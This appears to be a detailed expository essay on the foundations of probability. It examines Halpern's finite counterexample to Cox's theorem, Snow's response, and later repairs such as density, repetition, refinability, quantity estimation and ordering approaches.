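Textbooks usually define the probability of A given B as the probability of "A and B" divided by that of B, so the product rule holds by definition. Cox starts from Bel(A|X) instead, so he has to prove the rule. Halpern's example satisfies everything else Cox wanted to derive, but not the product rule.

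A betting argument can still reveal the fault if it includes bets that are called off when some condition fails. Suppose she knows that the winner is w10, w11 or w12, and an opponent pays her (3 − δ)/19 for a promise to pay 1 if w10 won. The opponent then sells her two other promises at prices she considers fair. One costs 3/19 and pays 3/5 if the winner is w10 or w11. The other costs 3/5, pays 1 if w10 won, and is fully refunded if w12 won. Buying both has the same effect as paying 3/19 for a promise of 1 if w10 won. She sold that same promise for (3 − δ)/19, so she loses δ/19 whoever won.

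### Published proofs with the same gap

Jeff Paris had already suspected a problem with Cox's proof. In 1994 he wrote, in a passage that Halpern quotes, that it is "not, perhaps, as rigorous as some pedants might prefer". His own version included the density assumption, which he admitted was not very appealing. Halpern's example shows that some such assumption is needed, and the example also affects several other results.

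The clearest illustration is a proof by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), which assumes from the start that beliefs in exclusive claims add. Let V and W exclude each other, and let x and y be the beliefs in them supposing B, and z the belief in B. One can find the belief in "B and (V or W)" by adding first and then applying F, or by applying F to each claim and then adding. The two results must agree:

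F(x, z) + F(y, z) = F(x + y, z)

If this holds for all values with x + y at most 1, the product rule follows. Setting x = 0 gives F(0, z) = 0. Because F is differentiable, the equation implies that F has the same slope in its first input at every x, so F(x, z) is x times a number that depends only on z. When x is 1, A is certain given B, so F(1, z) must be z. That number is therefore z, and F(x, z) = xz.

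The draw shows where the argument fails. Let z = 5/19, the belief in "w10 or w11". If the equation held for fifths, F(1/5, z) would have to be 1/19, since five of these add up to F(1, z), and three of them would make F(3/5, z) equal to 3/19. But once she supposes that w10 or w11 won, her only possible beliefs are 0, 2/5, 3/5 and 1. She has no claim with a belief of 1/5, so consistency doesn't require the equation there. The equation holds at the values that do occur, such as 2/5 and 3/5.

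The example also contradicts three theorems from artificial intelligence research. Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz used a version of Cox's theorem in 1986 to compare probability with other ways of handling uncertainty, and Heckerman used one in 1988 to give axioms for updating beliefs. Both versions assume that F and S are continuous, with F strictly increasing and S strictly decreasing. The reasoner in the draw meets those conditions, once one allows for inputs of 0, but her beliefs aren't isomorphic to probability. Halpern reports that the example also contradicts a version Aleliunas published in 1988, which has different assumptions.

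The example doesn't refute Aczél's 1966 theorem, because he assumed that beliefs take every value between impossibility and certainty, which is impossible with twelve entrants. But it does cast doubt on his proof. Aczél argued that the function for "or", which he called G, is associative because "A or B or C" can be grouped either way. As with F, this argument establishes associativity only for values that occur together.

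Whether his assumption supplies enough of these depends on how one reads it. It may mean that every value is the degree of belief in some claim given some information, or that every value occurs for each state of information separately. Halpern says that neither reading obviously closes the gap, though he finds it plausible that the second, stronger one does. Aczél told Halpern in 1996 that he knew of the problem. In a 1975 book, Aczél and Zoltán Daróczy had proved similar results under a stronger requirement, nonatomicity, which says that one can always divide a possible claim into smaller possible claims.

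Halpern also targeted a theorem from Terrence Fine's *Theories of Probability* (1973) that starts with rankings instead of numbers. The rankings have the form "V given U is at least as probable as V′ given U′". Fine claimed that numbers combined by an associative F can represent such a ranking if it compares every pair, is transitive, and ranks a conjunction higher when either of its two ingredients ranks higher. He also required a technical condition that holds automatically on finite domains.

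To refute this, Halpern ranks claims about the draw by the reasoner's beliefs. The ranking meets all of Fine's conditions. Any numbers that represent it must preserve its ties, which include the five coincidences in the table, and must keep w10 in the last row strictly below w7 in the third. The argument against associativity therefore works for any numbers that represent the ranking.

However, Fine didn't allow every state of information. On a finite domain, his restriction requires, in effect, that at least one entrant be in the running in every state he allows. Halpern thinks this is too strict, and in 1995 Fine suggested to him a looser condition under which the example works unchanged. For the original restriction, Halpern sketches a variant with a thirteenth entrant, w0, who is always in the running and holds 0.00001 of a ticket. He takes this amount from w3, w6, w9 and w12, which breaks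 the coincidences. For example, "w0 or w1" would have 3.00001 of the 5.00001 tickets held by w0, w1 and w2, which no longer matches the corresponding ratio in the last group. Taking the amount from w1, w4, w7 and w10 instead restores all five coincidences.

Mistakes of this kind also occur outside probability theory. In 1981, the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne described one in a model of how people choose, and said he knew of at least two more in the psychological literature.

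### What Cox had assumed

Halpern first presented the example at a conference in 1996, as a counterexample to Cox's own theorem. Snow pointed out in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains* (1998) that Cox had assumed associativity for all values. When the journal version of Halpern's paper appeared, Snow wrote in *Cox's Theorem* (1999), a message to a mailing list, that the assumption is on page 6 of Cox's 1946 paper, immediately after the associativity equation. He said that other scholars had criticized a colleague for relying on the theorem while its correctness seemed to be in dispute, and that he wanted to remove the "unwarranted cloud" over it.

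Halpern conceded the point in *Re: Cox's Theorem*, saying he was embarrassed and that Snow was "quite right". With that assumption, Cox's theorem doesn't apply to the draw, because no associative F fits the beliefs.

It's understandable that Halpern missed this assumption. He complained that Cox never collected his assumptions in one place, and noted that Cox's 1978 paper doesn't state this one explicitly. In his 1961 book, Cox doesn't set it out as a separate assumption either, and differentiates the equation as if it held everywhere. Snow (1999), in *counterexample to cox*, answered that the assumption was superfluous by 1978, because Cox then treated belief as a variable and plainly stated the range and density of its possible values.

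Halpern maintained that the correction changed neither his technical results nor their interpretation. He had shown that a certain set of conditions doesn't force beliefs to be probabilistic, and many published versions of the theorem assumed nothing stronger.

The draw also illustrates Halpern's complaint that the assumption is hard to justify for values that never occur together. To satisfy it, the reasoner would have to raise her belief in w10 from (3 − δ)/19 to 3/19, or change one of the other beliefs in the table. Her only reason to do so would be that F should be associative at 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, a combination that never comes up in the draw.

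Snow was therefore right that Halpern had not refuted the theorem Cox stated in 1946. That theorem remains valid, but anyone who uses it to argue that beliefs about a finite set of cases must be probabilities has to defend the extra assumption. Halpern made a similar point in *Re: counterexample to cox*, writing that people who rely on such arguments need to list their assumptions carefully and that very few had done so. He also called himself "a fan of probability", and noted in his original paper that there are many other justifications for using it.

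Cox's defenders reply that F was meant to be a general rule, not one for a single prize draw. A reasoner who uses the same F for every subject may meet a chain of claims in which her degrees of belief are 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5. Her beliefs about the draw would then lead her to two different degrees of belief in the claim at the end of that chain.

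## Repairs that add more propositions

Such a chain is easy to construct. Suppose a bag holds 19 balls, 11 of them green. Five of the green balls have a stripe, three of the striped balls also have a dot, and no other ball has either mark. Anyone who treats the balls alike will believe to degree 11/19 that the next ball drawn is green, to degree 5/11 that it is striped if green, and to degree 3/5 that it is dotted if striped. If the reasoner in Halpern's prize draw uses the same F for the bag, her degree of belief that the ball is dotted will be 3/19 if she groups these three values one way and (3 − δ)/19 if she groups them the other way.

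One family of repairs to Cox's theorem relies on examples like this. These repairs widen what a reasoner can have beliefs about until nearly every combination of belief values occurs somewhere. The equations for F and S then hold for all values, and the rest of the proof works.

### The density assumption

An early repair of this kind was the requirement in Aczél and Daróczy's 1975 book that one can always divide a possible claim into smaller ones. Halpern notes that this is stronger than the density assumption Paris used in 1994. Density, as Halpern restates it, is about nested sets of possible cases:

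For all numbers α, β and γ from 0 to 1, and every ε > 0, there are sets U₁ ⊇ U₂ ⊇ U₃ ⊇ U₄, with U₃ not empty, such that Bel(U₄|U₃) is within ε of α, Bel(U₃|U₂) is within ε of β, and Bel(U₂|U₁) is within ε of γ.

In the bag, U₁ contains all 19 balls, U₂ the green ones, U₃ the striped ones and U₄ the dotted ones. This chain matches α = 3/5, β = 5/11 and γ = 11/19 exactly. The assumption also requires chains that match every other triple as closely as one likes.

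Paris's other conditions are milder. The main ones are that F is continuous and strictly increasing and that S is decreasing. Halpern points out that the proof uses density only to extend the equations for F and S from values that occur together to all values, and that this step also relies on continuity.

No finite domain can meet the assumption. With n possible cases, a chain of four nested sets puts each case in one of five positions: outside U₁, or inside U₁ and none, one, two or three of the smaller sets. There are therefore at most 5ⁿ chains, or about 19 trillion for the bag. Each chain gives one triple, and finitely many triples can't come arbitrarily close to every triple of numbers. For a fair die, the smallest belief above 0 is 1/6, so no belief comes within 0.05 of α = 0.1. Terenin and Draper complain that, because of restrictions like this, many of the correct proofs don't cover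 even a roll of two fair dice.

An infinite domain may also fail the density requirement. Suppose someone knows only that a friend has picked a whole number. If they use the three-level assignment, they have infinitely many propositions but only three belief values. The requirement therefore restricts the reasoner's beliefs as well as the size of the domain.

### Adding coin tosses

Halpern describes two ways to relax the assumption so that the theorem applies to finite domains. The first is to add irrelevant propositions, such as the results of tossing a fair coin. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If these are listed in alphabetical order, the claim that the actual sequence is among the first k has a belief of k/1,024, for any k up to 1,024. Claims about three separate batches of ten tosses can therefore have beliefs of 593/1,024, 465/1,024 and 614/1,024. These are within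 0.0005 of 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5, and longer batches allow closer matches.

For this case, Halpern proved that if the beliefs about the original domain extend to a larger domain on which all of Paris's conditions hold, including density, then both the original and the extended beliefs are isomorphic to probability. Leonard Savage made a similar assumption in 1954 to justify one of his axioms about preference.

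The reasoner in the prize draw has no such extension, because density would make F associative and her existing beliefs already rule that out. The theorem therefore shows that she can't keep those beliefs, form finely graded beliefs about coins, and still meet the other conditions. It doesn't show that her beliefs about the draw are probabilities on some scale. She could avoid the conflict by not forming beliefs about coins. Halpern makes a related objection, that the repair requires beliefs about events "we were never interested in considering in the first place".

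For a person, declining to add propositions about coin tosses seems a poor defence, because the coins have nothing to do with the draw. It would be strange if her beliefs about the draw were acceptable only as long as nobody tossed a coin. But adding the coins helps only if she assigns finely graded beliefs to claims about them. The three-level assignment gives 1/2 to each of the 1,024 sequences, and to every other claim about them that is neither certain nor impossible.

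### One set of rules for every domain

The second relaxation leaves each domain as it is but considers many of them together. Halpern assumes a family of domains that all share the same F and S. For each α, β, γ and ε, only one domain in the family has to contain a suitable chain. A single rescaling then turns the beliefs in every domain into probabilities.

Every domain in the family can be finite, although there must be infinitely many of them. Each domain could be a bag of balls. For the triple 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, the bag could hold 200 balls, with 100 green, 70 of the green balls striped, and 21 of the striped green balls dotted.

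Halpern calls this perhaps the most reasonable way to recover the theorem. It fits the view that a belief of 1/2 should be equally strong whatever the subject. It also fits the practice of Jaynes, who wanted every problem to start with a finite set of propositions and allowed infinite sets only as well-behaved limits of finite ones. Such a limit makes sense only if the same notion of belief applies at every stage.

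Van Horn builds a similar idea into his version of the theorem as a requirement called universality. There must be a set of belief values with members in every interval between impossibility and certainty, however short. For any three values y₁, y₂ and y₃ in the set, some consistent state of information X must give three elementary propositions these beliefs:

Bel(A₁|X) = y₁

Bel(A₂|A₁ and X) = y₂

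Bel(A₃|A₁ and A₂ and X) = y₃

Van Horn defends this by comparison with ordinary logic, which applies to any subject about which one can form useful propositions. He argues that a logic of belief should at least handle three unrelated propositions with arbitrary degrees of belief. A logic that worked in only one domain would have little value. Mathematicians would have made little progress if every new field had needed its own rules of inference.

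The comparison supports using one F and one S everywhere, though Norton would reject even that, since he denies that any single set of rules governs inductive reasoning. It gives less support to the demand for a dense set of values. Classical logic applies to every subject with just two values, so wide application doesn't by itself require many. Van Horn gives a separate reason for density: a theory with intervals of forbidden values would be too restrictive.

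### Many states of information about one domain

Van Horn also disputes that a finite domain has only finitely many belief values. Halpern's notation conditions on propositions and leaves the background information implicit. If this background can vary, even one proposition can take a continuum of values.

Snow (1998) argued for this in a passage that Van Horn quotes. Some propositions describe events with an objective probability whose value nobody can tell in advance. A believer can adopt that value without having to detect minute differences in how confident she feels. Van Horn's example is the claim that a certain radioactive atom will decay within a given time. If that time is one hour, the probability is 0.5 for a half-life of one hour and about 0.29 for a half-life of two hours. Before anyone measures the half-life, the degree of belief could turn out to be any of a continuum of values.

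Van Horn adapts another of Snow's examples to avoid objective probabilities. In this version, you know only that a point lies somewhere on the perimeter of a right triangle with a given width and height. Van Horn suggests that your belief that the point lies on the vertical side should rise smoothly from near impossibility for a very flat triangle to near certainty for a very tall one.

The upper end of that range is wrong if belief is proportional to length. A triangle with width 4 and height 3 has sides of 3, 4 and 5, so the belief is 3/12, or 0.25. With width 5 and height 12, it is 12/30, or 0.4. The belief never reaches 1/2, however tall the triangle, because the sloping side is always longer than the vertical one. The example still yields a continuum of values. If you also learn that the point isn't on the sloping side, your belief becomes the height divided by the sum of the height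 and width, which can be anything between 0 and 1.

Universality concerns triples of beliefs, so one proposition is not enough, but three are. For example, tossing three bent coins once each has eight possible results. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, there could be information that those are the coins' chances of landing heads. A domain of eight cases can therefore satisfy universality while failing Paris's assumption, because Paris fixes the background information and Van Horn lets it vary.

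This repair requires F to stay the same whatever the background, which constrains the reasoner in the prize draw. Suppose that w4 held 8 tickets instead of 50,000, and that only the first four entrants were in the running. Together w1, w2 and w3 would hold 11 of 19 tickets, w1 and w2 would hold 5 of those 11, and w1 would hold 3 of those 5. She would then face the same contradiction as with the bag. Her beliefs about the original draw avoid the contradiction only if she would use a different F after hearing different ticket numbers, and she has no obvious reason to do that.

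Halpern still objects that all these repairs exclude a notion of belief with only finitely many levels. In *Cox's Theorem Revisited* he adds that they allow countably many levels. Van Horn remarks that Halpern doesn't say why anyone would want finitely many.

The exclusion comes partly from strict increase, as a run of coin tosses shows. The belief in eleven heads in a row is F applied to the belief in one more head and the belief in ten heads. Because the belief in one more head is below certainty, strict increase makes the result lower than the belief in ten heads. Each further toss therefore needs a lower level. Someone with 100 levels between impossibility and certainty will have used them all by the hundredth toss. At the next toss, she must either repeat a level or call a possible run impossible.

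After setting out these variants, Halpern wrote in *Re: counterexample to cox* that he found none of their sets of assumptions particularly compelling.

### Repeating the same event

Terenin and Draper tried to replace density with a more natural condition, that beliefs about an event must extend consistently to repetitions of it. If you can have beliefs about one roll of a die, you should be able to have beliefs about two rolls or twenty. They withdrew their paper in February 2020 because of a "critical error" that they could not repair "without completely changing the framework". They didn't identify the error in their notice. Part of the idea still works.

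The version of April 2017 has five axioms. In this report's notation, they come to the following:

1. Each degree of belief is a real number.
2. Sequential continuity: if the propositions A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on grow ever weaker, and A is the claim that at least one of them is true, then the beliefs in them rise towards the belief in A.
3. There is a conjunction function F.
4. There is a negation function S.
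5. Consistency under extension: the same rules must hold for repetitions. Given C about the first repetition and D about the second, the belief that A happens in the first and B in the second is F(Bel(A|C), Bel(B|D)).

The fifth axiom closes the gap that Halpern exploited. For any three belief values that occur somewhere, we can put the corresponding claims on three separate repetitions. Learning that one claim is true doesn't affect belief in the others, so the three values occur together and form a constrained triple. Suppose there are three separate prize draws. In the first, the winner is w4, w5 or w6, and the claim is "w4 or w5". In the second, the winner is w4 or w5, and the claim is "w4". In the third, the winner is w1 or w2, and the claim is "w1". The beliefs are 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5, and the reasoner again reaches two different degrees of belief that all three claims are true, so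 her beliefs about a single draw violate the axiom.

Repeated die rolls can also fill in missing belief values. The chance that three rolls of a fair die don't all give six is 215/216, so the chance that this happens in each of k separate sets of three rolls is (215/216)^k. As k grows, this chance falls towards 0 in steps smaller than 0.005. Longer sets of rolls make the steps as small as needed, so repeated rolls provide the dense set of values that a single roll lacks.

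Terenin and Draper also wanted more than finite additivity. An early version of their paper, *Rigorizing and Extending the Cox-Jaynes Derivation of Probability* (2015), stresses that statisticians routinely express uncertainty about quantities that vary over a continuous range, and sometimes about entire unknown distributions. It was intended mainly for Bayesian non-parametric inference, which puts probabilities on sets of distributions too varied for a fixed, finite list of parameters to describe.

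The standard theory of such probabilities uses countable additivity, which follows from finite additivity and sequential continuity. Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be mutually exclusive claims. By finite additivity, the probability that one of the first n is true is the sum of their probabilities. As n grows, the claim "one of the first n is true" has as its limit "one of the claims in the whole sequence is true". By sequential continuity, the partial sums therefore approach the probability of this limit, as countable additivity requires.

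For example, the probabilities that a fair coin first lands heads on toss 1, 2, 3 and so on are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. A finitely additive theory also allows someone to be certain that a friend picked a whole number while giving probability 0 to each number the friend might have picked. Sequential continuity rules this out, because it requires the person's belief that the number is at most n to approach 1 as n grows, and here that belief is 0 for every n.

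The derivation is short because the axiom already contains most of the conclusion. Given finite additivity, sequential continuity is equivalent to countable additivity, so anyone who rejects countable additivity, as de Finetti did, will also reject sequential continuity. Terenin and Draper acknowledge that using such an axiom in de Finetti's approach has long been controversial. They argue that the proof needs some form of continuity anyway, and that this form is natural.

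### A test with three rooms

The three-level assignment provides a simple test of the five axioms. In the earlier example of the ring in room a, b or c, it gives every undecided claim 1/2, F takes the smaller of its two inputs, and S(x) is 1 − x.

The first, third and fourth axioms hold, since the beliefs are numbers and these functions fit them. Sequential continuity holds because there are only eight different claims about the ring. The beliefs never fall along a sequence of ever weaker claims, and they reach their limit exactly because the sequence can change at most three times before it stays the same forever.

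The fifth axiom also holds. If someone hides the ring twice, there are nine possible results, and the same three levels can be applied to them. "A the first time and B the second" is certain if both parts are certain, impossible if either part is impossible, and undecided otherwise. Its value is therefore always the smaller of the two parts' values, as the axiom requires. The first four axioms hold for the nine results for the same reasons as before, and all five still hold after any finite number of further repetitions.

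So the assignment appears to satisfy all five axioms, yet no rescaling turns it into a probability, because the three rooms would total 1.5. The theorem as stated must be false, and its proof must contain an error.

The mistake is in the second lemma, which is supposed to show that F is strictly increasing. Its proof uses a sequence of ever weaker claims A₁, A₂, … and a fixed claim B that isn't impossible. Sequential continuity implies that the belief in "Aₙ and B" never falls as n increases. The conclusion that F is strictly increasing then rests on a subsequence along which this belief strictly rises. Let B be "the ring is in a or b", and let A weaken in two steps.

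| A | Belief in A supposing B | Belief in "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| an impossible claim | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a or b | 1 | 1/2 |

The belief in "A and B" rises from 0 to 1/2 between the first row and the third, but it doesn't rise at every step. Between the second row and the third, it stays at 1/2 while the belief in A supposing B rises from 1/2 to 1.

Later steps depend on this one. To obtain belief values near 0, the proof considers the claim that something is true in every repetition, and uses strict increase to show that belief in this claim keeps falling as repetitions are added. With only three levels of belief, the belief that the ring is in room a every time is 1/2 for two repetitions and still 1/2 for a thousand, so adding repetitions produces no new belief values.

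### What would rescue the proof

A stricter reading of sequential continuity would exclude the three-level assignment. It would require belief to rise whenever a claim becomes properly weaker, so "a or b" would have to be more credible than "a". Van Horn's 2017 theorem has the same condition.

But this reading is too strict for Terenin and Draper, who use the uniform distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1 to show that their axioms don't contradict one another. "The number is at most 1/2" is a weaker claim than "the number is less than 1/2", but both have probability 1/2 under that distribution. A better reading would require belief to rise only when the added possibilities have a belief above the value for impossibility. This permits the uniform distribution and still excludes the three levels, since room b has a belief of 1/2. Even then, the lemma's argument would cover only pairs of inputs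 that come from nested claims, but F has to be strictly increasing for all pairs.

Another repair is to read the fifth axiom as including an endless series of repetitions. Grillo describes this proposal in terms of the "indefinitely repeated experiment". On this reading, sequential continuity excludes the three-level assignment. Let Eₖ be the claim that the ring is in room b at repetition k and in room a at all other repetitions. Let Aₙ be the claim that none of Eₙ, Eₙ₊₁, Eₙ₊₂ and so on is true. The claims Aₙ grow weaker as n increases, and at least one must be true, because at most one Eₖ can be. But each Aₙ is undecided, so the beliefs stay at 1/2 instead of rising to 1 as sequential continuity requires. This repair removes the counterexample, but it doesn't show that every F that meets the axioms is strictly increasing.

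The simplest remedy is to assume outright, much as Paris does, that F is continuous and strictly increasing, and that S is continuous and decreasing. Repetition then replaces the density assumption. If an uncertain claim has belief u, the belief that it comes true in all of n repetitions falls as n grows. This belief can't level off at some value d above impossibility, because continuity would then give F(u, d) = d, whereas strict increase makes F(u, d) smaller than d. So it gets arbitrarily close to impossibility, and the belief that the claim fails at least once gets arbitrarily close to certainty.

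Repeating one of those nearly certain denials produces a sequence of values that falls in very small steps, as the die did. Separate repetitions can combine any three of these values, so the chains that Halpern's second relaxation needs exist, and each lies in a finite domain. His theorem then turns the beliefs into probabilities. Repetition can't replace the assumption of strict increase, but it is easier to accept than a bare density assumption, since few people who have beliefs about one roll of a die would refuse to have any about a second.

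Grillo is extending the repetition idea to experiments whose propositions don't follow classical logic, including quantum experiments. He observes that even a single coin toss doesn't satisfy the density assumption, and hopes that an endlessly repeated experiment is more likely to, because it always has infinitely many possible propositions. His paper cites the 2017 version of Terenin and Draper's work as an unpublished preprint and doesn't mention the withdrawal.

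## Repairs that work on finite domains

The repairs so far add propositions, domains or repetitions. Other theorems aim to cover a finite set of cases without adding to it. The three-level assignment and Halpern's prize draw are good tests of these theorems. Neither can be rescaled into a probability, so a correct theorem must contain an assumption that rules each of them out. In nearly every theorem, that assumption concerns something outside the finite set, either numbers that are nobody's degree of belief, finer cases, or symbols that nobody has used yet.

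### Imposing the equations on every number

The most direct repair is to assume the equations that density was supposed to supply. Halpern's Theorem 3 keeps Paris's milder conditions, that F is continuous and strictly increasing and that S is decreasing. It also requires the associativity equation for F and both equations for S to hold for all numbers from 0 to 1 for which they make sense. The longer equation for S presupposes the scale on which F is multiplication. The theorem applies to any finite domain, even a single coin toss. Requiring F to be strictly increasing rules out the three-level assignment. Associativity also excludes the draw, because no associative F fits the reasoner's beliefs.

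Halpern doubted that associativity would be enough without the equations for S, since the argument about negation also extends from the values that occur to all values. He notes that Cox's 1978 paper avoids those equations by assuming S(x) = 1 − x, an assumption he finds less compelling.

The assumptions of Theorem 3 turn out to be equivalent to its conclusion. Suppose that some continuous, increasing function p already turns a person's beliefs into probabilities, and let p⁻¹ be the function that converts them back. Define

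F(x, y) = p⁻¹(p(x) × p(y))

S(x) = p⁻¹(1 − p(x))

These two functions meet every condition, so a finite set of beliefs satisfies the assumptions exactly when it is already a probability on some such scale. The theorem correctly tests whether beliefs are probabilistic, but it gives no independent reason to make them so.

Nir Friedman proposed a condition that involves only beliefs somebody holds. Halpern reports Friedman's conjecture that Cox's conclusion follows on a finite domain if essentially all beliefs are distinct. Specifically, if U is a possible claim strictly stronger than V, and U′ is a possible claim strictly stronger than V′, then Bel(U|V) and Bel(U′|V′) may be equal only if U is U′ and V is V′. The three-level assignment violates this condition, and so does the draw, which depends on five coincidences between ratios. But Halpern points out that the condition also excludes uniform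 probability. Even one fair coin violates it, because heads and tails get the same belief.

If a rescaling may reorder beliefs, the conjecture is easy to prove. Almost any choice of weights on the same cases gives a probability distribution whose conditional probabilities are all different. Each belief can then be mapped to the corresponding probability, and the map is one-to-one because there are no ties on either side. This proves very little, though, because the map may send someone's strongest belief to a tiny probability. Halpern's definition of isomorphism requires a continuous rescaling, which can't shuffle the order, so this argument doesn't prove the conjecture under that definition.

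### Splitting a case into finer ones

Arnborg and Sjödin replaced density with a condition they call refinability. If a reasoner believes some claim to degree p on some supposition, then for any possible claim A, it must be possible to add a new subcase of A that has degree p given A, without changing any belief that doesn't mention the subcase. It must also be possible to make two new subcases independent, or mutually exclusive if their degrees leave room for both. The rationale is that whatever process produced a belief of degree p in one place could produce one in another. If adding a subcase leads to a contradiction, they think the original beliefs were at fault.

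Refinability only lets the reasoner reuse values she already has, but this is enough to rule out the draw without requiring a dense set of values. Her chain of beliefs 11/19 and 5/11 ended at w4 because there was no claim narrower than "w4 won" that she could believe with strength 3/5. Now suppose that three fifths of w4's tickets are red. The claim "w4 won with a red ticket" completes the chain, and her two groupings give it different values, 3/19 and (3 − δ)/19. She already believes in w1 with strength 3/5 when she knows that w1 or w2 won, so she can't object that she never holds beliefs of that strength.

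Arnborg and Sjödin also assume that a function G gives the belief in "A or B" when A and B are mutually exclusive, and that F and G are strictly increasing. The three-level assignment violates both assumptions.

They found that these conditions yield ordinary probability, on some scale, for models with finitely many belief values. They then found infinite models that meet the conditions and use real numbers as belief values, but that no rescaling turns into ordinary probability. They widened the conclusion rather than add an assumption to exclude such models. They did add a condition called closedness, under which F and S give a belief value for all inputs, and G does so for every pair of values that exclusive claims could have. The beliefs then fit inside an ordered field, a number system with the usual arithmetic in which any two numbers can be compared.

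An ordered field may contain infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. If ε is an infinitesimal, three cases might have probabilities of 1 − ε, ε − ε² and ε². The third case is possible, but no finite multiple of its probability would reach that of the second. On a finite domain, one can replace ε with a small enough positive real number without changing the order of any two beliefs. Arnborg and Sjödin note more generally that every finite model of this kind is equivalent to one with standard probabilities. Infinitesimals also make little difference to someone who maximizes expected utility, because she can treat probabilities that differ by an infinitesimal as equal.

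Refinability is easier to accept than requiring the reasoner to have beliefs about unrelated coins, because it concerns finer descriptions of cases she is already considering. But it still adds propositions to her original ones. If she has one uncertain belief of strength p, she can split that claim so that one part has strength p given the claim. That part has the lower strength F(p, p), and splitting it the same way produces a claim with a still lower strength.

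### Estimating quantities as well as propositions

Dupré and Tipler's *New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability* (2009) gives a proof that they call trivial, "as it should be". The proof extends belief from propositions to unknown quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature, and assumes nothing about continuity, associativity or density. V(q|X) is the reasoner's estimate of the quantity q given X. A proposition counts as a quantity equal to 1 if true and 0 if false, so Bel(A|X) is V(A|X).

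Three of their axioms do the main work:

- Strong rescaling: V(aq + b|X) = a·V(q|X) + b, for all real numbers a and b.
- Order: if X implies that q is at most r, then V(q|X) is at most V(r|X).
- The Cox axiom: for fixed B and X, the estimate of "q if B is true, and 0 otherwise" depends only on V(q|B and X).

Strong rescaling seems natural for temperatures, because someone who estimates 10 degrees Celsius should estimate 50 degrees Fahrenheit. When it is applied to propositions, the negation rule follows immediately, since "not A" is the quantity 1 − A.

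The product rule takes only a few more lines. By the Cox axiom, there is a function f, which may be different for each B and X, such that

V(q·B|X) = f(V(q|B and X))

Let q be a constant r. Its estimate is r whatever one supposes, and by strong rescaling the left side is r·Bel(B|X). So f(r) = r·Bel(B|X) for every real number r. Now let q be the proposition A, and the equation becomes

Bel(A and B|X) = Bel(A|B and X) × Bel(B|X)

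The constants replace density here. They take every real value, so they determine f everywhere, even if the reasoner considers only one coin toss.

Dupré and Tipler aren't quite right that Halpern's example violates homogeneity, which is strong rescaling with b = 0. The reasoner in the draw could estimate each quantity by averaging its possible values, weighted by her beliefs given the information she has. Her estimates would satisfy strong rescaling and the order axiom but fail the Cox axiom. For example, one quantity is 1 if w10 won and 0 otherwise, and another is 3/5 if w10 or w11 won and 0 otherwise. Supposing that w10 or w11 won, she estimates both at 3/5. When she knows only that the winner is w10, w11 or w12, she estimates them at (3 − δ)/19 and 3/19.

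The three-level assignment extends naturally to quantities if each is estimated as the midpoint between its lowest and highest possible values. An undecided proposition could be 0 or 1, so its estimate is 1/2. This rule also satisfies strong rescaling and the order axiom. If the temperature could be anything from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, the midpoint is 15 degrees, or 59 degrees Fahrenheit, whether we convert the midpoint itself or convert the endpoints and then take their midpoint. But the rule fails the Cox axiom. Suppose the ring is in room a, b or c. One quantity is 1 if the ring is in a and 0 otherwise, and a second is 1/2 if it is in a or b and 0 otherwise. Supposing "a or b", the rule estimates both at 1/2. Without that supposition, it estimates the first at 1/2 and the second at 1/4.

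So the proof depends on applying Cox's axiom to quantities. The three-level assignment satisfies the original axiom for propositions, and someone defending it can reject the extension to quantities. Strong rescaling also fixes the scale in advance. The geologist who reports squared probabilities violates that assumption because her reports for "porous" and "not porous" don't add up to 1, although her beliefs are probabilities on another scale. The theorem is therefore closer to de Finetti's work, which Dupré and Tipler set out to combine with Cox's, than to a claim about every possible way of measuring belief.

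### Starting from order alone

In *Scaled Boolean Algebras*, Hardy starts with an ordering instead of numbers. Each proposition in a Boolean algebra (a set of propositions closed under "and", "or" and "not") gets a place in an ordering that need not rank every pair. Hardy imposes two conditions. A proposition must rank strictly below any weaker one that it implies. The ordering must also respect relative complements. In the simplest case, if x and y both imply z, and x ranks above y, then "z and not x" must rank below "z and not y". Hardy proves that when x and y exclude each other, the rank of "x or y" depends only on the ranks of x and y, and rises with each of them.

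That is a form of addition, but it isn't yet probability. Hardy adapts an example by the mathematicians Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, who built it to refute a conjecture of de Finetti's. Suppose that a committee will appoint one of five candidates, a to e, and somebody makes these four judgments:

| More credible | Less credible |
|---|---|
| b or c | a or d |
| c or d | b or e |
| b or d | c |
| a or e | b, c or d |

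These judgments can form part of a complete ranking of all 32 propositions that satisfies both of Hardy's conditions, but no probabilities fit them. Each entry on the left would need a higher probability than the one beside it, so the left column would need a higher total. But the two totals must be equal, because a and e appear once in each column and b, c and d appear twice in each.

Hardy therefore adds a condition called divisibility. One must be able to split the cases finely enough that, whenever x ranks below y, some part of y ranks equal to x. For a finite algebra, Hardy proves that this condition holds exactly when some probability distribution respects the ordering. For example, beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three cases satisfy it, because one can split the cases into five, three and two equal pieces. If every pair is ranked in a finite division of this kind, all the smallest pieces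 rank equally, so one can compare two propositions by counting pieces. No such division exists for the five candidates.

Strict order excludes the three-level assignment, which ranks "a" and "a or b" as equally plausible. Hardy's conditions allow the draw because they apply to one ordering at a time, and the reasoner's beliefs given any fixed information are ordinary probabilities.

The five candidates also help to test a better-known derivation. Knuth and Skilling (2010), in *Foundations of Inference*, derive the rules of probability from the symmetries of a lattice, here a set of propositions ordered by implication. They don't use negation, continuity or differentiability. *Cost-Based Intuitionist Probabilities on Spaces of Graphs, Hypergraphs and Theorems* (2017) lists the symmetries. A weaker proposition gets a strictly higher value. Using "or" to join the same proposition to both sides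 of a comparison preserves the order, and grouping makes no difference. Other rules cover combining separate problems and chaining one supposition to another.

If the 32 propositions about the candidates are numbered in order of credibility, the numbers satisfy all the listed conditions on "or" for mutually exclusive claims. The number for "x or y" is a function of the numbers for x and y, because there are no ties. Yet no rescaling turns that function into addition. The symmetries therefore can't force the sum rule if they only have to hold within one lattice of five cases. Deriving it requires the same rule for "or" to work for larger problems too. Halpern's draw raises a similar difficulty for the product rule, since its beliefs already satisfy the sum rule and the chains of suppositions it contains are consistent.

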